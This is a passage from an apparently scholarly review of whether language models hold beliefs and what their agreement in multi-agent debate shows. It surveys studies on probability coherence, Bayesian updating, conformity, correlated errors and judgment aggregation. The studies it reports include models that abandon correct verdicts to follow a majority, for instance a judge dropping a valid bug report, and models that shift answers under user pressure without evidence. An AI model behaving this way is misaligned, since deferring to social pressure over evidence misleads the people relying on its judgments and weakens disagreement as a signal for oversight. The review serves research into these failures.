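The reply is convincing if the goal is to supervise AI systems. It also means that a verdict for a claim is no evidence that the losing debater accepts it. If training worked as Irving and colleagues hope, both debaters might well give the same true answer in their opening statements. They would agree because the same kind of judge had rewarded both for true answers, not because either had persuaded the other.

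## Whether language models have the beliefs these models assume

The agreement theorems and most epistemic logics assume participants who know or believe things. Language models produce text, and if that text does not express beliefs, a theorem about believers may not apply to two models that end up stating the same number.

### The argument that they have no beliefs

Konigsberg (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models at all. At first sight they suit it better than people do. Two copies of one model have identical weights, which look like a common prior, and in most debate protocols each model reads everything the other writes. Konigsberg accepts that different models have different priors and that all of them have limited computing power, but he thinks the main obstacle is that their outputs lack three features of belief:

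- **Beliefs are about the world.** A model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It may write that the chance of rain is 70% because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without giving rain itself a probability of 0.7.
- **Evidence revises beliefs.** A model that changes its answer during a debate has received a longer input and computed a new output from it. It had no earlier belief to revise.
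- **Beliefs belong to someone.** The believer acts on them and has a stake in whether they are true.

Konigsberg's second argument does not depend on whether models have beliefs. Aumann's agents disagree because each has evidence the other lacks. Two copies of a model given the same prompt have the same evidence, and their answers differ only because the software picks words partly at random. Two different models turn the same input into different outputs, but he does not count this as a difference in evidence.

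Konigsberg therefore distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Agents with a common prior P *genuinely disagree* about a claim A if P(A | Π₁) ≠ P(A | Π₂), where Π₁ and Π₂ are the cells that represent what each has observed. Two systems *pseudo-disagree* about an input x if f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are the random procedures that produce their text. An agent who learns of a genuine disagreement can usually rule out some states of the world, as in the nine-state example. Konigsberg concludes that a pseudo-disagreement rules out no states, so it is evidence about the models but not about the claim. He thinks agreement among models is just as uninformative about the claim, because similar training leads to similar text.

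The second argument does not cover models that receive different inputs, because the definition of pseudo-disagreement compares answers to the same input. Developers often give models different inputs. In Shi and colleagues' maze experiment, for example, each model saw only half the map and so had private evidence in Aumann's sense. Konigsberg has to rely on the first argument in such cases.

### Knowledge without a mental state

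Computer scientists have ascribed knowledge to machines for decades without crediting them with minds. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, and Halpern and Moses describe a system by its possible runs, which are complete histories of what happens in it. At any moment, each process has a local state, made up of its program, its memory and the messages it has received. A process "knows" a fact if the fact holds at every point in every run where the process has that same local state.

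Suppose a language model looks up a patient in a hospital database and reads that she is allergic to penicillin. If the database is never wrong, she has the allergy in every run where the model has read that entry, so the model knows it, but it would not know it if one such entry in a thousand were wrong. This definition does not depend on whether the model has an inner life or on what it writes next.

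Adding probabilities to the runs gives Aumann's framework. The runs that fit a local state form a cell, and in the second case the allergy has a posterior of 0.999 in that cell. Aumann's proof uses only the cells and how probability is distributed within them, so the agents don't have to hold the posteriors as beliefs. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) argues that, with suitable notions of conditioning and knowledge, the theorem holds however the agents formally describe their uncertainty. The framework also weakens Konigsberg's point about revision, because an Aumann agent's posterior depends only on its current cell, much as a model's output depends on its current input.

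However, the posterior that an analyst assigns to a model's local state may differ from the probability the model writes. A model that has read the database entry might still put the probability of the allergy at 70%. Aumann's theorem then applies to the posteriors assigned to the two models, but the numbers in the transcript may never agree. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to make AI agents' reasoning auditable, rightly calls applying the theorem to debates among language models "a modeling assumption, not a theorem".

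### Calibrated numbers and public statements

Collina and colleagues' calibration-based protocols set no condition on where the stated numbers come from. If it rains on 70% of the days when a model writes "70%", people can plan by its forecasts even if it wrote the number only because it was a likely continuation of the text. Konigsberg's first argument then matters much less than the model's track record.

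Language models can be overconfident in debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked models debating each other how confident they were of winning. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. If both debaters put their chances at 75%, they are overconfident by an average of 25 points, whatever the topic and whoever wins.

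Commitment accounts require only public statements, so Konigsberg's argument does not affect them.

### Evidence in the weights

Models trained on different data may also carry different evidence in their weights. Konigsberg replies to this objection that a difference between models is information about the models, not about the world. But the difference can be information about both. Suppose one model's training data included a large trial of a drug and the other's did not, and they disagree about whether the drug works. The trial's results depended on the drug, the first model's weights depend on the results, and its answer depends on its weights. If we count the weights as part of each model's local state, the two models have different private evidence even when they receive the same prompt.

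Konigsberg also points out that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. This is a fair reply to people who infer that a model has beliefs because its internal representations track the truth. But a thermometer reading is good evidence of the temperature, so a system without beliefs can supply evidence.

A second model's answer can be evidence about a claim whether or not it agrees with the first model's answer. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, one model judges 80% of such claims correctly and another 60%, and their errors are independent. If the first model answers yes, the claim's probability rises to 80%. If the second model also answers yes, the probability rises to about 86%. If the second model answers no, the probability falls to (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%.

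The evidence is weaker when models make the same mistakes. Thomson Reuters reports that *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) found highly correlated errors within and across model families. According to *TRACE*, a debate among copies of one model is close to a single agent, and each added agent helps only to the extent that it reduces the correlation. Even so, leading models often disagree. In Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), five of them judged 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, and they were not unanimous on 63%.

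### Unreliable answers and right answers

Konigsberg's view is most plausible for two answers from the same model to the same prompt. Imagine a model that always answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and in effect tosses a coin on the other 20%. A single answer is right 90% of the time. Asking the same question twice gives these results:

| The two answers | How often this happens | Chance that the first answer is right |
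|---|---|---|
| agree | 90% | 94% |
| differ | 10% | 50% |

If the answers differ, the question must be one that the model answers yes or no at random, so yes and no are equally likely to be right. The disagreement is strong evidence that the first answer is unreliable, and anyone who trusted that answer should lower their confidence in it from 90% to 50%.

Konigsberg partly concedes this, allowing that widely differing answers can show that a question is difficult or badly specified, but he calls this a fact about the question and the models' training, not about the world. Yet someone who learns that an answer was random has to change their confidence in the claim. His conclusion that pseudo-disagreement carries no evidence is therefore too strong, although he is right that it may give no reason to prefer either answer. Finding out which is correct would take other evidence, such as a source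 that both models can check.

### Do the stated probabilities fit together?

Whether language models have anything like credences, or degrees of belief, is partly an empirical question. One test is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that a forecaster should regard as fair but that together lose money whatever happens. For example, a forecaster who gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5 should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, for a certain loss of 10 cents.

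Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely it was that a stock's return the next day would fall within various ranges. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, each in a separate session. Including follow-up experiments, they collected 365,100 answers. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either of the two, although the first two probabilities sum to 0.7833. The average profit that a bettor could guarantee from such inconsistencies ranged from 0.2% of the total stake against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% against Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

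This incoherence depended far more on how the questions were asked than on random noise. When Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of its answers were identical every time. Asking about all 14 ranges in one query almost eliminated the incoherence, while irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased it. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they measured the coherence of responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Their follow-up experiments covered only one model and one subject.

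*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same contrast with 30 groups of related questions about future events. When three models answered each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book in almost every combination of model and probability rule. When the questions were answered within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. If so, a model may act as if it had a coherent credence during one debate and a different one in the next.

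People's probability judgements are incoherent too, so incoherence does not prove that models have no beliefs. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that the models' systematic errors resembled people's.

### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Credences should also be coherent over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedure as coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next piece of evidence. This definition does not mention priors or beliefs, so it applies to anything that predicts and updates. Suppose a model gives a claim 60%, assigns equal probability to good and bad news, and would move to 80% after good news and 20% after bad. The average is 50%, ten points below its current prediction. By the paper's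 formula, a bettor could use this gap to win up to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the model's initial wealth whatever the news.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies such a condition to models that answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. The models' predictions drifted at first, although their own earlier answers contained no new information about the question.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured belief updating using the probabilities that models assign to text, rather than asking models for numbers. In one example, a speaker mentions a preference for social observers, and the test measures how much this remark raises the probability of "Jane Austen" relative to "William Shakespeare" as the speaker's favourite author. Bayes' rule gives the correct change, based on how much more probability the model assigns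 to the remark after one name than after the other. Across 6,460 such cases, the correlation between correct and actual changes rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

All the models updated in roughly the right direction, but by too little. For that Qwen model, the log odds changed on average by about 0.48 times the correct amount, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four only about doubled them. Imran and colleagues suspect this is partly because the remarks were much less probable as text than the names. They tested only models that had not been further trained as assistants, with at most about 15 billion parameters.

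Newer models can do much better when they reason first. Filbry and colleagues invented five worlds, each with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models the prior and all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the correct protein averaged more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the correct posteriors, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent's performance.

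Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on a harder version that required a simulation, which it could not run. Given access to Python, it wrote its own simulation and matched the ideal agent. These tests show that models can calculate with probabilities they are given, which is different from having credences of their own. A second test, a game of 20 questions about animals, came closer to testing for such credences by checking whether a model's beliefs followed from its own judgements about each answer. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning, was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

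Updating by Bayes' rule is not always best in practice. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but others that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so updating on it correctly does not help.

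Long debates may be a particular problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends Imran and colleagues' measure to models' internal and stated beliefs, and finds that both become less Bayesian over an interaction. Pressure can also change a model's answers without any evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), one prompt requires the model to choose between trusting its training texts and trusting the user. Some answers changed under such demands, which a Bayesian agent would have ignored unless it took the user's insistence as evidence.

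A model may state coherent probabilities but not act on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's decisions match its stated probabilities. An earlier version, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, used diagnosis problems and set out conditions that would show the stated probabilities cannot be real beliefs. Comparing probabilities with decisions is a better test of belief than checking coherence alone because, as Konigsberg points out, believers act on what they believe.

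### What each account requires

The formal accounts differ in what they require of the participants:

| Requirement | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | common belief and collective acceptance; Lorini's arguments built from beliefs; dialogue rules that tie assertions to what the speaker believes |
| Posteriors from a common prior, which an analyst can assign without assuming beliefs | the theorems of Aumann, of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, and of Aaronson |
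| Only calibrated reports | the protocols of Collina and colleagues |
| Neither beliefs nor calibrated reports | argument graphs; commitment stores; knowledge defined by local states; most forms of judged debate |

Prover-estimator debate is the main exception among forms of judged debate, because its estimator has to state consistent probabilities. An analyst can assign posteriors to any two models, but the theorems in the second row predict what the models will write only if the models state those posteriors. Current models that use reasoning or code can come close to doing so when someone supplies the prior and the likelihoods, but nobody supplies them in a dispute over a claim such as the mask policy.

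## Whether arguments or mere exposure make language models converge

Language models tend to converge on an answer when they read one another's answers, whether or not they have beliefs. Researchers mostly study this in multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, revise their own and then usually vote. If the models converge because they weigh the arguments, their agreement is some evidence for the answer. But they may copy the answers they see, or change their own because they were asked again.

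### Debaters as urns

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) propose a model in which debate leaves an agent's accuracy unchanged on average. Each agent is like an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer. To answer a question, the agent draws a ball and puts it back. It then adds a matching ball for each of its peers' answers, ignoring any reasons they give. Formally, the urn is a Dirichlet distribution that the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

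Suppose an agent's urn holds three balls with the right answer and two with a wrong one, so its chance of answering correctly is 0.6. It sees one answer from a peer with an identical urn. With probability 0.6 the answer is right, and four of the agent's six balls are then right. With probability 0.4 the answer is wrong, and three of the six are right. The expected share of right balls is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

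If a of the n balls are right, the expected share of right balls after one answer is (a + a/n)/(n + 1), which equals a/n for any a and n. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value is its current value a martingale.

The result requires the peers to be as accurate, on average, as the agent. If the peer's urn has four right balls out of five, the agent's expected share rises from 0.6 to 0.63. But the peer also sees the agent's answer, so its expected share falls from 0.8 to 0.77, and their average stays at 0.7.

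Such agents can still come to agree. Suppose there are two possible answers and five agents, each starting with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Every agent sees all five answers, including its own, so they all add the same five balls.

| | First answers | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent is right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that all five agree | 8.8% | 12.3% |
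| Chance that the majority is right | 68.3% | 66.7% |

Agreement rises because the first answers affect every urn in the same way. If four of the five are wrong, each urn then holds four right balls and six wrong ones, and the agents tend to make the same mistake in the next round. The majority vote becomes slightly less accurate because it cannot correct errors that most agents share. Over many rounds the mix of balls stabilizes, since each new ball matters less in a fuller urn, but the balls can still be mostly wrong.

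Choi and colleagues tested debate among five copies of a small language model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy was right 72.1% of the time, the best debate format 73.8%, and a vote on the copies' first answers 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the formal model predicts.

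They also nudged Qwen agents towards the majority's answer. This improved on ordinary debate, but the average never exceeded 76.3%, still below the simple vote. A version in which agents never gave up a right answer reached 83.6%. That version is unusable in practice because it needs the answer key, but it shows how much debate could gain if agents recognised right answers.

### When debate adds accuracy

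The average stays flat because right and wrong answers have equal influence. Weighting answers by confidence can give right ones more influence. Suppose the peer in the first example is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, and the agent adds two balls for a confident answer and one for an unsure one. The expected share of right balls rises to 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 0.63. If the peer is confident only when it is wrong, the share falls to about 0.57.

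In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that weighting answers by confidence improves expected accuracy if more confident answers are more often right. Models don't always meet this condition, and Prasad and Nguyen found them overconfident in debates. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two small models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take one another's confidence into account.

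On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions held out of training, the trained Qwen debaters scored 35.0%, compared with 33.5% for a vote among untrained copies. For Llama, the scores were 35.2% and 29.0%. It is not clear how much of the improvement is due to confidence, because models trained to combine answers without a reward for stating confidence accurately, and starting from more varied answers, scored 35.3% and 35.0%.

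The variety of the first answers matters because debate is less likely to help if none of them is right. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most. At least one of the five was right on 91% of questions for Qwen and 90% for Llama, compared with 79% and 74% when the five were drawn at random. However, this method can weaken a correct majority. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, it keeps both wrong ones. For both models, debates that started this way were about two points less accurate than a simple vote on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

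A right answer held by a minority helps only if the other agents can recognise it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain of debate over voting into three parts:

gain = (right minority answers recovered) + (right answers that nobody had at first) − (right majority answers lost).

Suppose the majority vote before debate is right on 70% of questions, only a minority of models is right on another 15%, and no model is right on the remaining 15%. If debate corrects the vote on 40% of the questions where a minority was right and 10% of those where no model was, but makes 5% of the correct votes wrong, accuracy rises by 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 percentage points. At the same correction rates, debate lowers accuracy if it makes more than about 11% of the correct votes wrong.

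Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of an argument affects a model's choice. They took pairs of right and wrong reasoning, removed every stated answer and matched the two for length. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the right reasoning made the model favour the right answer more than the wrong reasoning did. The average difference in log odds was at least 2, which corresponds to odds at least about seven times as high. The reasoning would not have affected a pure urn agent, because it contained no answers to count.

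The overall benefit of debate in this study is less clear. Four Qwen3-4B debaters averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. But most of that lead came from one set of 60 questions about morality, where the score rose from 30% to 50%.

Another model, by Hu and colleagues, predicts that debate can beat voting. As Yoa, Sim and colleagues explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), it treats each answer as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question. If at least one first answer fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept, the debaters' updates tend to amplify it. Yoa and colleagues consider this model compatible with the urn model, because the urn model describes debates in which nothing distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In their own system, a lead model answers alone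 and consults another only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest low confidence.

### Seven judges who became unanimous

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measures how quickly disagreement disappears among language models. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, and Shu checked their verdicts by running the code on a full set of tests. The models first judged the code independently. In each of three further rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts without names, along with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged the code again.

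Shu dropped a piece of code whenever any judge's response contained no readable verdict. The results below cover the 291 pieces that remained through every round.

| Round | Unanimous | Split 4–3 | Verdicts changed since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 39.5% | 10 pieces | – |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 pieces | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | none | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | none | 0.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed, with the majority right on 91.8% of the pieces before the debate and 92.4% after it, a difference of two pieces. In a slightly larger sample, 96.3% of the judges who changed their verdicts in the first round moved towards the majority of their peers, excluding ties.

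The urn model predicts a weaker effect. An urn agent that sees four answers of one kind and two of the other becomes only somewhat more likely to give the first, whereas these judges nearly always sided with the majority when they changed their answers. Following the majority can make individual judges more accurate, because they adopt the group's verdict, but it cannot improve that verdict.

The lost disagreement had been useful for finding errors. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces, but at least one judge dissented on 16 of them, so a developer could have picked those out for checking. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 pieces, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports a similar loss for medical questions, where disagreement can show that a system should leave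 the decision to someone else.

Shu also tested an outside check by replacing each judge's vote in turn with a verdict based on a fifth of the tests. Before the debate, this changed the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials, always for the better, though the eight involved only two pieces of code. It changed no majorities after any debate round, because replacing one vote can only reverse a 4–3 split and almost none were left.

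### Second looks, labels and reasons

To test whether the judges became unanimous because they found one another's reasoning convincing, Shu repeated the first debate round under three other conditions. In one, the judges took a careful second look at the code without seeing anything from their peers. In another, they saw their peers' real verdicts but no reasoning. In the third, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications. The comparison covers the 280 pieces of code with readable verdicts in every condition.

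| Condition | Unanimous afterwards | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Second look without peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Full debate | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the increase therefore occurred without any contact between the judges. One likely reason is that judges corrected slips in their first verdicts on their own, which would make them agree more often, at least on code that most of them can assess. Seeing real verdicts added six percentage points to the gain from a second look, and seeing the reasoning as well added another 4.3 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). The reasoning therefore probably had a small effect.

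The share of verdicts that changed was similar in all four conditions, between 10.4% and 11.8%, but the peers influenced the direction of the changes. Among judges that saw random verdicts, 89.5% of changes, excluding ties, went towards the majority, even though it contained no information about the code. One judge that had correctly found a bug gave up its verdict because "the majority of reviewers" had called the code correct.

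These results have several limits:

- Most of the judges were their providers' smaller and cheaper models.
- Deciding whether code works is not much like debating a contested policy. A smaller test on mathematics problems gave similar results, with unanimity rising from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, but did not repeat all the controls.
- The judges saw only the first 400 characters of each peer's reasoning, which may have cut off the best arguments.
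- The 309 excluded pieces were much more contested. More than a quarter had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.4% of those that remained.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in most of the exclusions. Without it, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in the first round. But the results give little evidence about the hardest cases, where good arguments might matter most.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used similar controls on harder material in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions and focused their analysis on 1,040 on which the copies disagreed.

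| Condition | Answers changed on disputed questions | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Vote accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Second look without peers | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Peers' answers only | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Reading peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but it did not make their vote more accurate, and the exchange used 57% more text. Without peers, the share of answers that agents changed ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. An experiment that reports only how often debaters change their answers can therefore greatly overstate the influence of debate.

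Hao and colleagues also identified 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after a second look and after seeing its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. The reasoning did not usually lead these agents to the right answer. The agent corrected a mistake in 146 cases, gave up a right answer in 166, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 175.

In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose the answers that an agent saw from its four peers, and the agent was right far more often when more of those answers were correct. It was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

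*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gives reasoning a larger role. It compares the influence of a peer's whole message with that of the final answer alone and the reasoning alone, and reports that reasoning accounts for 69% of the influence. However, the reasoning-only version removes only the line with the final answer, so the remaining text may still reveal it. The paper also shows that models favour answers they believe are their own. Labelling a peer's response as the model's own previous answer multiplied the odds of the model choosing that answer by 2.1 to 3.7, although the text was the same.

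These findings are compatible. Zhao and colleagues show that reasoning can shift a model's answer and that correct reasoning has an advantage over incorrect reasoning of the same length. In a real debate, though, there may be more arguments for the wrong answer, and models may already have corrected the easy mistakes on a second look. If so, arguments change many answers without making the group's verdict much more accurate.

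### Moral dilemmas and the order of speaking

Many contested questions have no answer key. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated whether the writer, the other party, both or neither was at fault, and could also reply that they needed more information. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

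In one protocol, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts and explanations. Claude and GPT agreed immediately on 66.1% of the dilemmas, agreed in a later round on 24.5%, and never agreed on 9.4%. GPT revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. In debates with GPT, Claude revised 28.2% of its verdicts and Gemini revised 41.2%.

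In the other protocol, the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT now readily agreed with Claude. Nearly 90% of their debates ended in the first round when Claude went first, compared with only about 40% when GPT did. The 40% figure is well below the 66.1% for models that answered independently, so seeing GPT's verdict may have made Claude more likely to disagree.

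Sachdeva and van Nuenen separately estimated how strongly each model stuck to its own last verdict and how strongly it followed verdicts others had already given in the same round. The estimates are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Following each verdict already given in the round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
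| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

GPT was therefore the model least likely to change its verdict once it had given one, but the most likely to agree with the others if it had not. This is difficult to explain if the arguments decided the outcome, since both protocols let the models read each other's explanations. Speaking order could also change the group's verdict. In debates among all three models, the group cleared the writer in over 70% of cases when GPT spoke first and Claude third, but not when Claude spoke second.

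Instructions had less effect than the order. When told to value consensus as much as correctness, models revised their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and without right answers to compare against, they could not tell whether models that changed their verdicts to match others had improved them.

Research on how models converge lags behind the strongest models of late 2026. Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that newer models, which reason before they answer, may behave differently. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) has more recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate open-ended opinion questions. It compares each model's position before and after the debate, and varies their tone between friendly, neutral and hostile.

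### When models fail to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can agree when they have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of those starting numbers within 50 rounds. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. Every message arrived.

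Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failed runs reached the time limit. With Qwen3-14B, mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

The agents could have agreed by the second round if they had all followed a rule such as "take the lowest number proposed in the first round". They lacked a shared convention for choosing among equally good options, and giving reasons could not make up for that. In a debate over a factual claim, the first votes often produce a clear majority. Here the starting numbers were scattered, so there was usually no majority to follow.

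Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones. Even one made success much rarer. The malicious agents kept the group from settling on any number, but hardly ever got it to settle on a bad one.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a remedy from the older theory of distributed computing, which holds that some procedure can guarantee agreement as long as fewer than a third of the agents are malicious. One method is to discard the most extreme proposals before anyone sees them. If there may be one malicious agent and the proposals are 3, 18, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 49, each honest agent sees only those from 18 to 24.

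Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. In one set of ten runs with two malicious agents, the honest agents agreed once without the filter and every time with it. With no malicious agents, the filter still raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. But the malicious agents had instructions to push towards the extremes, and the filter removes extreme values. A malicious agent that proposed more moderate numbers might have got past it.

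The filter controls what the agents see and does not improve their reasoning. The agents in this experiment exchanged no reasons. The method also needs proposals that can be ordered, such as numbers. It is not obvious, for example, which of several arguments about masks would be the most extreme.

### How many independent votes?

A unanimous panel is impressive only if its members could easily have disagreed. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent votes. Suppose k voters make errors with the same variance, v, and every pair of voters has an error correlation of r. The average of their errors has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent voters' errors has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

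n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Seven agents with an error correlation r of 0.5 count as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent voters. Adding more agents hardly helps, since the effective number of independent voters cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the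 time.

The task may partly explain these correlations. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and counted any departure from the human majority as an error. If several models share a defensible minority reading of a sentence, they all appear to make the same mistake. However, the effective number was also about two in a separate test where models chose the better of two responses.

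The errors of Kohli's judges were correlated even though the judges never saw one another's answers. Debate strengthens this correlation. As agents converge on the same verdicts, both the correlation of their errors and the effective number of votes approach 1, however many agents there are. By the third round of Shu's experiment, the seven judges agreed on all but two of the 291 pieces of code, so polling all seven added almost nothing to asking one. Shu recommends applying an outside check to the first verdicts, before the judges debate or reconsider them.

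## Whether agreement on a claim is agreement on the reasons

Seven judges may all call a piece of code correct, each for a different reason. A majority of a group can also reject a claim even when each reason for it has majority support.

### When a majority contradicts itself

Suppose three agents accept that everybody should wear a surgical mask if masks protect others and there are enough masks, but not otherwise. They vote on each condition and on the policy.

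| | Masks protect others | There are enough masks | Everybody should wear one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority of agents can accept each of two conditions yet reject the policy that follows from them, even when every agent is consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this paradox in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit extended it to groups of any kind. Majority voting can produce it whenever the issues include three or more statements that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed.

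If the group votes only on the conditions and derives the policy from them, it adopts a policy that two of its three members reject. If it votes only on the policy, it rejects the policy but has no reason to give, because a majority believes that masks protect others and a majority believes that there are enough masks.

No other voting rule fully solves the problem. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that if the issues include two statements and a suitable compound of them, such as "p and q", no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

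| Condition | What it requires | A way out that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | the rule handles any combination of consistent, complete individual judgments | allow only some combinations |
| Collective rationality | the group's judgments are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them | let the group abstain |
| Anonymity | all agents count equally | let one agent decide |
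| Systematicity | the verdict on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, in the same way for every statement | vote on the conditions and derive the policy |

List (2002) explores the first way out in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. Majority voting gives consistent verdicts if the agents can be placed in a line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of agents, the majority then always agrees with the agent in the middle. The three agents in the mask example cannot be lined up this way, because each is alone in its verdict on one statement and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. A designer cannot count on real disagreements meeting this condition.

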